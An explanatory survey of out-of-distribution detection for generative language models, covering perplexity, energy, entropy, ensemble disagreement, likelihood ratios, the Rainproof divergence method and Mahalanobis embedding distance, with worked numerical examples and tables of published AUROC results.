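# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs to generative language models: uncertainty, embedding distance and layer trajectories

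## What counts as out of distribution, and what a detector must do

An input to a machine-learning system is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a source sufficiently different from the data that count as familiar, which are called *in-distribution* (ID). OOD detection is the task of recognising such inputs. Most early work concerned classifiers, which assign an image or a text to one of a fixed list of classes. The problem is harder for generative language models, the systems behind chatbots, machine translation and automatic summaries, because they answer an unfamiliar input as fluently as a familiar one.

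Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, describe a summarizer trained on BBC articles. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". To detect unfamiliar inputs, they used the model's internal state to compute a separate score that rises as an input departs from the training data. The score worked well on summaries and on most of the translation data they tried. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that the same kind of score did poorly on mathematics problems. They proposed a substitute, along with an explanation based on how a language model builds its output and what happens to the text inside the model in the process.

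### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama2, an open-weight model family that Meta released in 2023, has 32,000 of them. Given an input $x$, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding procedure picks one, adds it to the text, and the step repeats. The probability of a whole output $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of the steps:

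$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already produced. If a model answers "7 + 5 =" with "1" at probability 0.9 and then "2" at probability 0.8, the answer "12" has probability 0.72. Each token becomes part of the context for the next one, so an early mistake can lead to more mistakes. Ren and colleagues argue that this makes unfamiliar inputs more dangerous in text generation than in classification. They also argue that a model that can write any text has far more ways to be wrong than a classifier with ten labels.

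Between the input and these probabilities lies a stack of layers, 32 of them in the version of Llama2 with 7 billion parameters. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer revises that vector in the light of the surrounding tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*. Texts differ in length, so to compare two of them researchers usually average the hidden states of all tokens, which gives one vector per text. That average is what *embedding* means here. With $h_l^t$ for the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $l$, the embedding at layer $l$ is

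$$y_l = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_l^t$$

Ren and colleagues compute the average at the final layer only, once for the input and once for the output. Wang and colleagues keep the average for every layer and treat the sequence $y_0 \rightarrow y_1 \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow y_L$ as a path, called the *layer trajectory*.

Developers first pretrain a generative language model on a very large general corpus, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Ren's group fine-tuned a summarizer on BBC articles with short summaries, and Wang's group fine-tuned Llama2 on 360 arithmetic word problems. After fine-tuning, a new input could be compared with either the pretraining corpus or the fine-tuning set, and the corpus is larger by many orders of magnitude.

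### A score, a threshold and two kinds of error

Wang and colleagues state the detection problem as a search for a score $f(x, y, \theta)$, which may use the input, the output and the model itself, together with a threshold $\epsilon$. The pair should make this sum as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{ID}}\left[f < \epsilon\right] + \mathbb{P}_{\text{OOD}}\left[f > \epsilon\right]$$

The left-hand term is the share of ID examples that pass, and the right-hand term is the share of OOD examples that the detector flags. Less familiar examples should get higher scores. OOD is the *positive* class, so flagging an ID example is a false positive and missing an OOD example is a false negative. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. The sum weights both error rates equally and does not account for how rare OOD inputs are in practice, so a threshold that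 maximizes it may work better on a benchmark than in a product.

In theory, the best possible score is the ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, which is how likely the input is under the unfamiliar source divided by how likely it is under the familiar one (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score catches more OOD inputs at any given rate of false alarms. But someone who builds a detector usually has only ID examples and doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will be, so they can't calculate the numerator. Every score based on ID examples alone therefore contains an unstated guess about the unfamiliar source. Much of the disagreement between published results arises because these guesses suit some test data better than others.

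Researchers report the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare scores without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD examples caught against the share of ID examples wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD example scores higher than a random ID example. Suppose a detector gives four ID inputs the scores 1, 2, 4 and 7, and four OOD inputs the scores 4, 5, 6 and 9. Each of the sixteen pairs of one ID and one OOD input earns one point if the OOD score is higher and half a point if the scores tie.

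| OOD score | ID scores below it | Ties | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 4 | none | 3 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 4 | none | 3 |
| 9 | 1, 2, 4, 7 | none | 4 |

The points total 12.5, so the AUROC is 12.5 divided by 16, or about 0.78. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and random scores would give 0.5 on average. Below 0.5, unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower scores than familiar ones. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all eight would not change it. Some papers multiply it by 100.

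*FPR95* is the share of ID examples wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD examples. With four OOD inputs, catching three would be only 75%, so the threshold must catch all four by flagging every score of 4 or more. This also flags the ID inputs with scores 4 and 7, so FPR95 is 50%. The measure depends heavily on the lowest-scoring OOD examples. If the OOD input at 4 had scored 0 instead, FPR95 would rise to 100%, while the AUROC would fall only to 0.63.

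Papers differ on which class is positive. *EulerLoRA* (2026), a paper on a fine-tuning method, gives the positive label to ID examples, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD examples wrongly accepted when the threshold retains 95% of ID examples. On the eight scores above, retaining all four ID inputs means accepting everything up to 7, including the OOD inputs at 4, 5 and 6. The same detector on the same data now has an FPR95 of 75%. The AUROC stays the same as long as the direction of the score is reversed along with the labels.

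### Familiar to what?

All of this assumes that someone has decided which examples are ID. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives the usual general answer that a detector should reject any input dissimilar to the training set. This is clear enough for a classifier with a published set of labelled images, but almost unusable for a large language model because, as Valdenegro-Toro notes, outsiders don't know what the training sets contain. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the most opaque topics, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlap with its evaluations.

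Publishing a model's training corpus would not fully settle which inputs are OOD. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, observe that training on web-scale text has blurred the boundary between ID and OOD, since little ordinary text lies clearly outside the training distribution. One way around this is to use a small corpus with a sharper boundary. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) considers a character-level model trained only on TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no typing errors. Stories with typos are then OOD almost by construction, but the result concerns a toy model.

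Most practical work defines ID by something other than the pretraining corpus. One option is the fine-tuning data, which Ren and colleagues use. For a model fine-tuned on BBC articles, CNN articles are then OOD, even if the pretraining corpus contained many of them. The builder has the fine-tuning data, so this definition works even when the pretraining corpus is secret. But the detector then measures how far an input departs from the fine-tuning task, and a model with broad pretraining may handle the flagged inputs well.

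A chosen *reference set* works even without fine-tuning. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, defines OOD inputs as those that differ from the deployment reference, even if pretraining included them, and fits the detector on 200 to 250 ID examples per task. Shaheen and Mendelson have a similar situation in mind, where a company runs an assistant for one domain and each request is either in scope or a matter for some other system. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, report that representations from frozen pretrained models already support accurate detection, so a reference set can be enough. But whatever the set leaves out becomes unfamiliar, so a set drawn from a shop's spring enquiries may make every question about Christmas delivery look strange.

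A third standard defines OOD by what the base model can already do. Wang and colleagues could not inspect Llama2's pretraining data, so they counted a dataset as OOD if it exceeded the base model's capabilities. This standard too requires no knowledge of the corpus, but it makes the label depend on the model, so a problem can be OOD for Llama2 and ID for its successor. It also equates unfamiliar inputs with ones that are too hard for the model, so a detector that succeeds at finding OOD inputs is partly succeeding at finding hard ones.

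Of these standards, the reference set seems the easiest to defend, mainly because others can inspect it and object. None of the standards captures everything that can change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data and still fail when the goals or the form of the interaction shift. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal complain more broadly that the term is ambiguous enough for people to believe they have made progress on OOD data when that progress holds only in limited cases.

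### Near and far, topic and task

Shifts can be described more specifically by degree. For the BBC summarizer, Ren and colleagues class articles from other news publishers as *near shift* and online forum posts and chat dialogues as *far shift*. Wang and colleagues start from simple arithmetic word problems and class other collections of such problems as near, and algebra, geometry and precalculus as far. For Shaheen and Mendelson, a near shift can occur within a single dataset, with one class of news story as ID and the rest as OOD. These papers have no common measure of "near", so their near-shift results are hard to compare. Texts from a differently labeled source also don't necessarily have a different distribution. In Ren's translation experiments, none of the scores identified legal texts as OOD, and those texts shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other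 test set did.

The other way to classify out-of-distribution text is by the kind of shift. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide the features of a text into two groups for a classification task. Semantic features depend on the label. In a film review, for example, words like "best" or "beautifully" help show whether the review is positive. Background features, such as the word "movie", are independent of the label. Going from film reviews to book reviews is a *background shift*, because "book" replaces "movie" while the language of praise stays much the same. A *semantic shift* introduces classes that were missing from training, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. Changes of domain and style are mostly background shifts.

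Their experiments, which used models that are tiny by current standards, showed that the division is useful because the ranking of detectors can reverse from one kind of shift to another. They compared a classifier's confidence in its chosen label with the perplexity of a small language model, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. With film reviews as ID and Yelp business reviews as OOD, perplexity reached an AUROC of 0.987 and confidence only 0.575. When the shift consisted of unseen news categories, perplexity reached 0.602 and confidence 0.789.

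Arora and colleagues set aside a further kind, *task shift*, where the input belongs to a different task, arguing that users usually know what a system is for. That assumption was fair for a sentiment classifier in 2021 but is weaker for a general assistant, where users can enter a sonnet, a tax question or a request to debug a script. For such a system, task shift may be the most common kind of shift.

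### Unfamiliar, wrong or harmful

People often want an OOD detector to warn them that an answer is wrong or a request is dangerous, but these are different from an input being out of distribution. In Arora's experiment, the classifier was slightly more accurate on the Yelp reviews that perplexity reliably flagged (94.4%) than on in-distribution data (93.8%). Models also make errors on in-distribution inputs, and Valdenegro-Toro points out that a model can consistently get some examples wrong even within its own training set.

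Paplhám and colleagues show that OOD detection and abstention differ in their ideal scores as well as their test data. The ideal score for OOD detection is the likelihood ratio, which does not depend on whether the answer is correct, while the ideal score for deciding when to abstain is the expected error on that input. When they compared fourteen methods on image datasets with repeated human labels, some methods that ranked at the top for one purpose ranked at the bottom for another. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither uncertainty about the label nor distance in a model's internal features measures the chance that an input came from a different distribution. They trained a small image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with those of the cats,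 and a distance score reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Training a language model to predict all sorts of text should do more to encourage features that separate unfamiliar inputs than training a classifier on three labels. Their results are therefore a reason to test language-model detectors, but don't by themselves show that such detectors fail.

Whether an input is harmful is also a separate question from whether it is OOD. *At the Edge of Understanding* treats jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training, as one form of OOD input, and Saghir uses toxic messages as the OOD class against a reference set of harmless ones. This can work when harmful requests look unusual, but a detector may miss a dangerous question that is short, polite and grammatical, and may flag a harmless one in a rare dialect unlike anything in the reference set. In some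 of Saghir's tests, the toxic messages tended to score as more familiar than the harmless ones.

### Three families of score

Uncertainty scores use the probabilities the model assigns to its own output tokens, on the theory that unfamiliar inputs lead to less probable text. Distance scores measure how far the embedding of an input or output lies from the embeddings of the reference set. Trajectory scores measure how much the embedding changes from layer to layer, using the layer-by-layer embeddings of ID examples as the standard. Perplexity, an uncertainty score, requires only token probabilities. Distance and trajectory scores require hidden states, so anyone who can use a model only through an interface that returns text cannot compute them.

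## Scoring by the model's own uncertainty

Uncertainty scores come from work on classifiers, which tend to give their chosen label a lower probability when an input is unfamiliar. The scores are harder to apply to generated text, because an output consists of many choices instead of one and several outputs may be equally good.

### Scores from one output

For each token $v$ in the vocabulary $V$, the model's last step yields an unbounded number called a *logit*, $f_v$. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

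$$p(v) = \frac{e^{f_v}}{\sum_{u \in V} e^{f_u}}$$

In a classifier, the *maximum softmax probability* is the probability of the most likely label. Ren and colleagues adapted it to text by averaging the probabilities of the output tokens and changing the sign, so that a higher score means less familiar:

$$s_{\text{MSP}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Perplexity uses the logarithms of the same probabilities:

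$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right)$$

Suppose a model answers "6 × 7 =" with the tokens "4" and "2", at probabilities 0.95 and 0.9. The perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\ln 0.95 + \ln 0.9}{2}\right) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.9}} \approx 1.08$$

A perplexity of 1 means complete certainty, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step. If the model had written "48" with the same two probabilities, the perplexity would also be 1.08, because the formula doesn't compare the output with the right answer. *Inv-Entropy* (2025), a paper on measuring uncertainty in language models, argues more generally that token probabilities greatly understate uncertainty because models can be "confidently wrong".

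The logarithm makes perplexity more sensitive than the average token probability to a single improbable token. In a twenty-token output where every token has probability 0.95, lowering one to 0.001 reduces the average only from 0.95 to 0.90 but raises perplexity from 1.05 to 1.48. Both scores take almost no extra computation, since the model already computes the probabilities as it generates text.

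The *energy* score, $-\ln \sum_v e^{f_v}$ averaged over the output, takes equally little compute and uses the logits $f_v$ directly. Adding 5 to every logit would leave all the probabilities unchanged but lower the energy by 5, so energy retains information about the overall size of the logits that softmax discards.

*Entropy* measures how widely the model spreads its probability at a given step:

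$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v)\ln p(v)$$

Suppose the chosen token has probability 0.5. The entropy is 0.69 if one other token has the remaining 0.5, and 4.15 if a thousand other tokens share it equally. Perplexity is the same in both cases because it depends only on the chosen token's probability.

*Predictive entropy* applies the same formula to whole outputs, summing over every text the model could produce. Llama2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens already allows about a billion two-token outputs, so exact calculation is infeasible. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, describe two ways to estimate it. One is to sample $S$ outputs and average their negative log-probabilities, each divided by the output's length. The other is to average the entropies $H_t$ along the outputs. This second estimate tends to be more stable, and it can be computed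 from just the one output that the system generates for the user.

### Ensembles and dropout

An *ensemble* is a set of models that developers train separately on the same data from different random starting points. The models should agree on inputs that resemble the training data. On other inputs nothing forces them to agree, so their disagreement can serve as a sign of unfamiliarity. To measure it, Malinin and Gales average the predictions $P_1, \dots, P_M$ of the $M$ models and take the entropy of the average, which they call *total uncertainty*. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual models leaves the *mutual information*:

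$$I = H\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} P_m\right] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\left[P_m\right]$$

If two models each give probability 0.5 to each of two possible tokens, total uncertainty and each model's own entropy are both 0.69, so the mutual information is zero. If one model instead gives the first token 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, the average is still an even split and total uncertainty is still 0.69, but each model's own entropy is only 0.06. The mutual information is then about 0.64, nearly all of the total.

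Ensembles require considerable computation. Malinin and Gales trained ten translation models for each language pair, and every input must pass through all ten. Estimating mutual information accurately also requires separate samples from each model. To avoid this extra sampling, they propose a variant, *reverse mutual information*, which measures how much less probable the ensemble's outputs are under the individual models than under the ensemble itself. Estimating it requires only the outputs that the ensemble produces in normal use.

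*Monte Carlo dropout* avoids training several models. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step. Leaving it on after training makes every run use a slightly different network, so $N$ runs can serve as a makeshift ensemble. This still takes $N$ times as long as a single run, which Ren and colleagues consider infeasible in practice. *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (2023) pursues distillation, which trains a model that needs less computation to reproduce the predictions of an ensemble.

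### Ambiguous data and missing data

These methods try to separate two sources of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* or data uncertainty comes from the task itself. For example, a French sentence may have five good English translations, and more training data won't reduce them to one. *Epistemic* or knowledge uncertainty, which an OOD detector needs to pick up, comes from a lack of training data and would shrink if developers collected more.

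A single model's softmax probabilities mostly reflect aleatoric uncertainty because training rewards the model for matching how often each token follows a given context. If two continuations each follow a context half the time in the data, the best possible prediction is 0.5 for each, however many examples the model has seen. If a context is unlike any in the training data, no examples constrain the probabilities. Softmax still makes them add up to 1, so they can't indicate that none of the options has any support. The model may spread its probability widely on such an input or put nearly all of it on one token.

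Malinin and Gales gave French sentences to an ensemble that translates English into German. The models copied the French words into the output with high confidence, so their total uncertainty was lower on these unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. None of the total-uncertainty scores reached an AUROC above 0.271, far below chance. Reverse mutual information reached about 0.80, because the models' predictions still differed somewhat when they copied. On English sentences with the words in random order, total uncertainty did much better, at up to 0.845, but reverse mutual information was still higher, at 0.969.

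Disagreement scores didn't always do much better than total-uncertainty scores. When the unfamiliar inputs were transcripts of spoken English, the best total-uncertainty score was 0.741 and the best disagreement score was 0.750. In speech recognition, the two performed about equally well. Malinin and Gales attribute this partly to the task's low data uncertainty, since a recording normally has only one correct transcription. With so little ambiguity, total uncertainty is already close to what a detector needs.

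The claim that softmax scores track ambiguity also needs a qualification, because a model can look uncertain when it is right if several valid answers share the probability. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested sixteen uncertainty methods on five language models with 539 questions, each in three versions: one with a single correct answer, one with several valid answers (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one with too little context to answer without asking for clarification. It measured how well each method's scores ranked bad answers above good ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is random. Perplexity averaged 0.556 on the single-answer questions and 0.372 on those with several valid answers.

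Perplexity also performed worse, scoring 0.415, when the unanswerable versions were added to the single-answer questions, but for the opposite reason: ambiguous questions lowered the uncertainty estimates. So softmax scores respond to a spread of possible outputs, and a vague question doesn't necessarily produce one. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* that dividing uncertainty into two kinds is too coarse. They separate ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge and the randomness of decoding, and find that the dominant component can change with the model's size and the task.

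### Perplexity on unfamiliar articles and sentences

The best-known evidence against perplexity as an OOD score comes from Ren and colleagues (2022). They built their BBC summarizer on PEGASUS, a summarization model from Google, and computed several uncertainty scores on its summaries of other material. The AUROCs below are based on ten runs per input for dropout and one for the other scores.

| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Other news publishers | Reddit stories | Forum threads | Chat dialogues |
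|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average softmax probability | 0.343 | 0.616 | 0.877 | 0.715 | 0.826 |
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Energy | 0.460 | 0.592 | 0.960 | 0.899 | 0.981 |
| Dropout, average perplexity | 0.497 | 0.774 | 0.976 | 0.947 | 0.956 |

Perplexity worked fairly well on Reddit stories and chats but did worse than chance on CNN and DailyMail articles. A BBC article had a higher perplexity than a CNN or DailyMail article in about 58% of pairs. Using ten dropout runs raised the AUROC only to chance, while the distance scores in the same paper separated these articles much better.

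A model may be confident in its output for an unfamiliar article when that output is a stock phrase. The model gave the summary "All images are copyrighted" for a story about a man who fled the police by jumping into a creek, and again for one about a man who found a skull-shaped crisp. Human raters gave both summaries the lowest possible mark. Because the phrase is fixed, the last word probably adds very little to the perplexity once the model has written "All images are". This is a conjecture, since Ren and colleagues published only a score for these summaries that combines perplexity with distance.

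Perplexity did worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs in translation. With an English-French model trained on data from a 2015 translation competition, its AUROC was below 0.5 on six of nine test sets.

| Test set | AUROC of perplexity |
|---|---|
| Koran | 0.657 |
| Reddit comments | 0.633 |
| News, 2014 | 0.570 |
| News discussions, 2015 (development set) | 0.496 |
| News discussions, 2015 (test set) | 0.494 |
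| Law | 0.392 |
| Medical | 0.363 |
| Subtitles | 0.359 |
| IT | 0.343 |

Two of the six values are so close to 0.5 that they are no better than guessing, but the other four show a real reversal. The legal texts' overlap with the training data may explain their result, but the medical and IT texts overlapped with it much less. A plausible explanation for their results is formulaic language, since leaflets and manuals repeat set phrases that have one standard translation.

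### The probability of the input itself

All of these scores use the probability of the output. A generative model can also assign a probability to the input, $p(x)$, but this can fail badly at detecting unfamiliar inputs, even though a low value seems the most direct sign of unfamiliarity. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* by training Glow, a generative image model, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then giving it photographs of house numbers.

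Nalisnick and colleagues measured the results in bits per dimension, the negative log-probability divided by the number of colour values in the image, so a lower figure means a more probable image. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the difference is about 3,300 bits in favour of the unfamiliar house numbers. Similarly, a model of clothing images assigned higher probability to handwritten digits than to clothes, and the effect also appeared in two other types of generative model. However, a model of house numbers did not assign higher probability to the CIFAR-10 photographs. For one class of models, Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the gap mathematically by the location and variance of the two sets of data and the curvature of the model.

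Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, offered both an explanation and a remedy. They divide an input into a background part $x_B$, which follows general statistics, and a semantic part $x_S$, which carries the patterns specific to the familiar data. If the two parts are independent,

$$p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$$

and the background can dominate the product. In the clothing and digit images the background was literally the black area: the share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-likelihood. In bacterial DNA, the share of the letters G and C played the same part. For text, the paper suggests very common words as the background and the rarer, meaningful words as the semantic part.

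The remedy is to train a second model that learns only the background. Ren, Liu and colleagues made its training data by replacing a random share of the characters or pixels, usually 10% to 20%, which destroys the specific patterns but roughly preserves the overall statistics. With $p_0$ for this background model, the OOD score is

$$s(x) = \ln p_0(x) - \ln p_\theta(x)$$

If both models give the background about the same probability, it cancels and only the semantic part remains. The score has the same form as the theoretically optimal ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$, with the background model in place of the unknown OOD source. Using a background model makes the assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like explicit, so a builder can examine or replace it.

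| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| Known bacteria | Bacteria discovered later | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The gain was smallest on the bacteria test, the most realistic of the three. The researchers also used a separate set of OOD examples to choose the amount of noise, though they report that simulated OOD data can serve the same purpose.

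With language models, a suitable background model often exists already. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the pretrained model as $p_0$ and its fine-tuned version as $p_\theta$. If fine-tuning has made an input much more probable, the input resembles the fine-tuning data. If fine-tuning has hardly changed its probability, it probably does not. They report that the ratio detects OOD inputs effectively, including OOD questions in question-answering systems. The method needs no further training, but both models have to process every input.

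Without a background model, the likelihood of an input mainly measures how familiar the input is from pretraining. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) checked this with OLMo, a language model whose training corpus is public, and found that a statement's perplexity was closely related to how often its word sequences occurred in the corpus. Likelihood is therefore useful for detecting inputs that are poorly represented in pretraining, but less useful to a company whose assistant should handle only tax questions, since a common question about football would also have low perplexity.

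*AP-OOD* (2026) tested input perplexity in a setting that suits it, with the whole pretraining corpus as the ID data. The model was Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile, a broad collection of text. Perplexity reached an AUROC of 0.992 on Twitter posts, 0.895 on texts about Covid and 0.859 on clinical texts, but only 0.651 on posts from the forum 4chan and 0.483 on a collection of reports. Its average of 0.776 beat the 0.678 of a standard embedding-distance score, but the paper's own method did better than both, at 0.867. These results are compatible with Ren's summarization results, which concerned the perplexity of the output and a much narrower set of ID data, but they show that perplexity shouldn't be ruled out in every setting.

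### Comparing whole distributions: Rainproof

Perplexity uses only one probability per step. In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) use the entire distribution over the vocabulary at each step. They call their setting black-box because it requires no hidden states, but an interface that returns only text or the top few probabilities would not be enough.

Their method compares distributions with the Rényi divergence, which is zero when two distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as they differ:

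$$D_\alpha(p \,\|\, q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\ln \sum_{v \in V} p_v^{\alpha}\, q_v^{1-\alpha}$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls how much the improbable tokens count. Low values give them more weight and tended to work better, which suggests that these tokens contain information about the input.

Rainproof has two versions. The one that needs no reference set scores an input by the average divergence between the model's distribution at each step and the uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this divergence becomes $\ln |V| - H_t$, where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size and $H_t$ is the entropy at step $t$. With 32,000 tokens, that is 10.4 when the model is completely certain and 0 when it gives every token the same probability. The printed formula therefore rises with confidence, although the paper also describes it as a measure of uncertainty.

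High confidence can indicate that an input is out of distribution. In one of the paper's examples, a Spanish-to-English translator received a Catalan sentence and returned it unchanged, much like the copying that Malinin and Gales observed. But perplexity, which falls as confidence rises, also detected the same language shifts better than chance. Anyone who implements the score should first check on real data whether high or low values indicate an out-of-distribution input.

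If a reference set is available, the procedure is different:

1. For each reference input, generate an output and average its token distributions over all steps. Store the resulting distribution.
2. Do the same for the new input.
3. Compute the divergence between the new distribution and each stored one. The smallest value is the score.

A human reviewer can also look at the closest stored example to judge whether the detector's result makes sense. Using more than about 1,200 reference examples made little difference.

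Darrin and colleagues tested both versions on translation models and on a chatbot for tasks such as booking. The language shifts replaced a model's usual language with a close relative, such as Catalan for Spanish. The domain shifts used material such as medical or parliamentary text, and the dialogue shifts used other kinds of conversation. They also tested BLOOMZ, a multilingual language model not specifically trained on German, with German sentences as the OOD inputs. Their paper reports average log-likelihood, which ranks examples exactly as perplexity does.

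| Score | Language shift | Domain shift | Dialogue shift | German on BLOOMZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Average softmax probability | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Energy | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Rainproof, no reference set | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Rainproof, reference set | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Embedding distance | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

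Using the whole distribution improved detection on all three shifts for the smaller models. On BLOOMZ, every score without a reference set was close to guessing, and even the best score was far from reliable. The version without a reference set took about 2 milliseconds per input, and the version with one took about 90.

A detector that catches more unfamiliar inputs does not always improve the system's output more. When the researchers set each detector to discard up to 20% of the familiar inputs, perplexity caught 44% of the unfamiliar ones and Rainproof without a reference set caught up to 62%. But the average quality of the remaining translations, measured by overlap with human translations, rose slightly more with perplexity, from 48.1 to 55.3, compared with 54.8 for Rainproof.

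### Newer domain tests and the effect of length

*Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) shows the familiar weakness on near shifts. It tests a model tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, using the entropy of the model's distribution over the vocabulary as the OOD score. The AUROC was 0.783 for law questions and 0.762 for medical ones, but only 0.611 for ARC-Easy, another collection of school science questions. The best of several Bayesian variants, which represent uncertainty inside the model, reached 0.843 on law and 0.853 on medicine, but none exceeded 0.617 on ARC-Easy. The low ARC-Easy scores may not be a failure, since a model tuned on one set of school science questions can probably answer another, and its confidence may be justified.

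Answer length can distort any of these comparisons. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested eight uncertainty scores as signs of wrong answers, using four models and four question-answering datasets. The probability of a whole output is a product of numbers below 1, so longer answers automatically look more uncertain. Some common automatic measures of correctness also penalize longer answers. When the score and the measure share this bias, the score can get a higher AUROC by tracking length. Under such measures, answer length alone was competitive with real uncertainty scores. When another language model judged correctness, which agreed better with human judgments, length ranked last.

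In OOD detection the labels come from the source of the data, so a biased measure of correctness can't cause this problem, but output lengths can still differ between sources. Suppose every ID output has 10 tokens, every OOD output has 50, and the model gives each token a probability of 0.95. The whole-output probability is 0.60 for the ID outputs and 0.08 for the OOD ones, so a detector based on it would have an AUROC of 1 even though every token has the same probability. Perplexity, which divides the log-probability by length, removes the effect in this artificial case and would be 1.05 for both groups. But real token probabilities can vary with length, and Santilli and colleagues found significant correlations with length, some positive and some negative, for several of the scores they tested.

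## Scoring by distance from familiar embeddings

Distance scores don't use the probability of the output, so a stock phrase that the model gives high probability can still score as unfamiliar if its embedding is far from those of familiar examples.

### Fitting a Gaussian

Ren and colleagues used models with two parts: an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which generates the output. For the BBC summarizer, the procedure runs as follows:

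1. Run the encoder on 10,000 BBC articles from the training data. Average the final-layer hidden states of each article's tokens to get an input embedding $z$.
2. Run the decoder on the human-written summary of each article and average its final-layer hidden states to get an output embedding $w$.
3. Compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the input embeddings, then do the same for the output embeddings.
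4. For a new article, compute $z$, generate a summary, compute $w$ from the generated tokens, and measure how far each embedding lies from its own reference mean.

The covariance matrix contains the variance of the reference set in each dimension and the extent to which the dimensions vary together. With $n$ reference embeddings $z_1, \dots, z_n$, it is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i - \mu)(z_i - \mu)^\top$$

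Together, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ define a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. The *Mahalanobis distance*, in its squared form, is

$$\text{MD}(z) = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

The inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides the squared displacement in each direction by the variance in that direction. Suppose the embeddings have two dimensions and the reference set is centred on the origin, with a variance of 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically. The point (2, 0) then has a distance of $2^2/4 = 1$, and the point (0, 1) has a distance of $1^2/0.25 = 4$. The second point is closer to the origin in Euclidean distance, but it is less familiar because the reference set varies little vertically.

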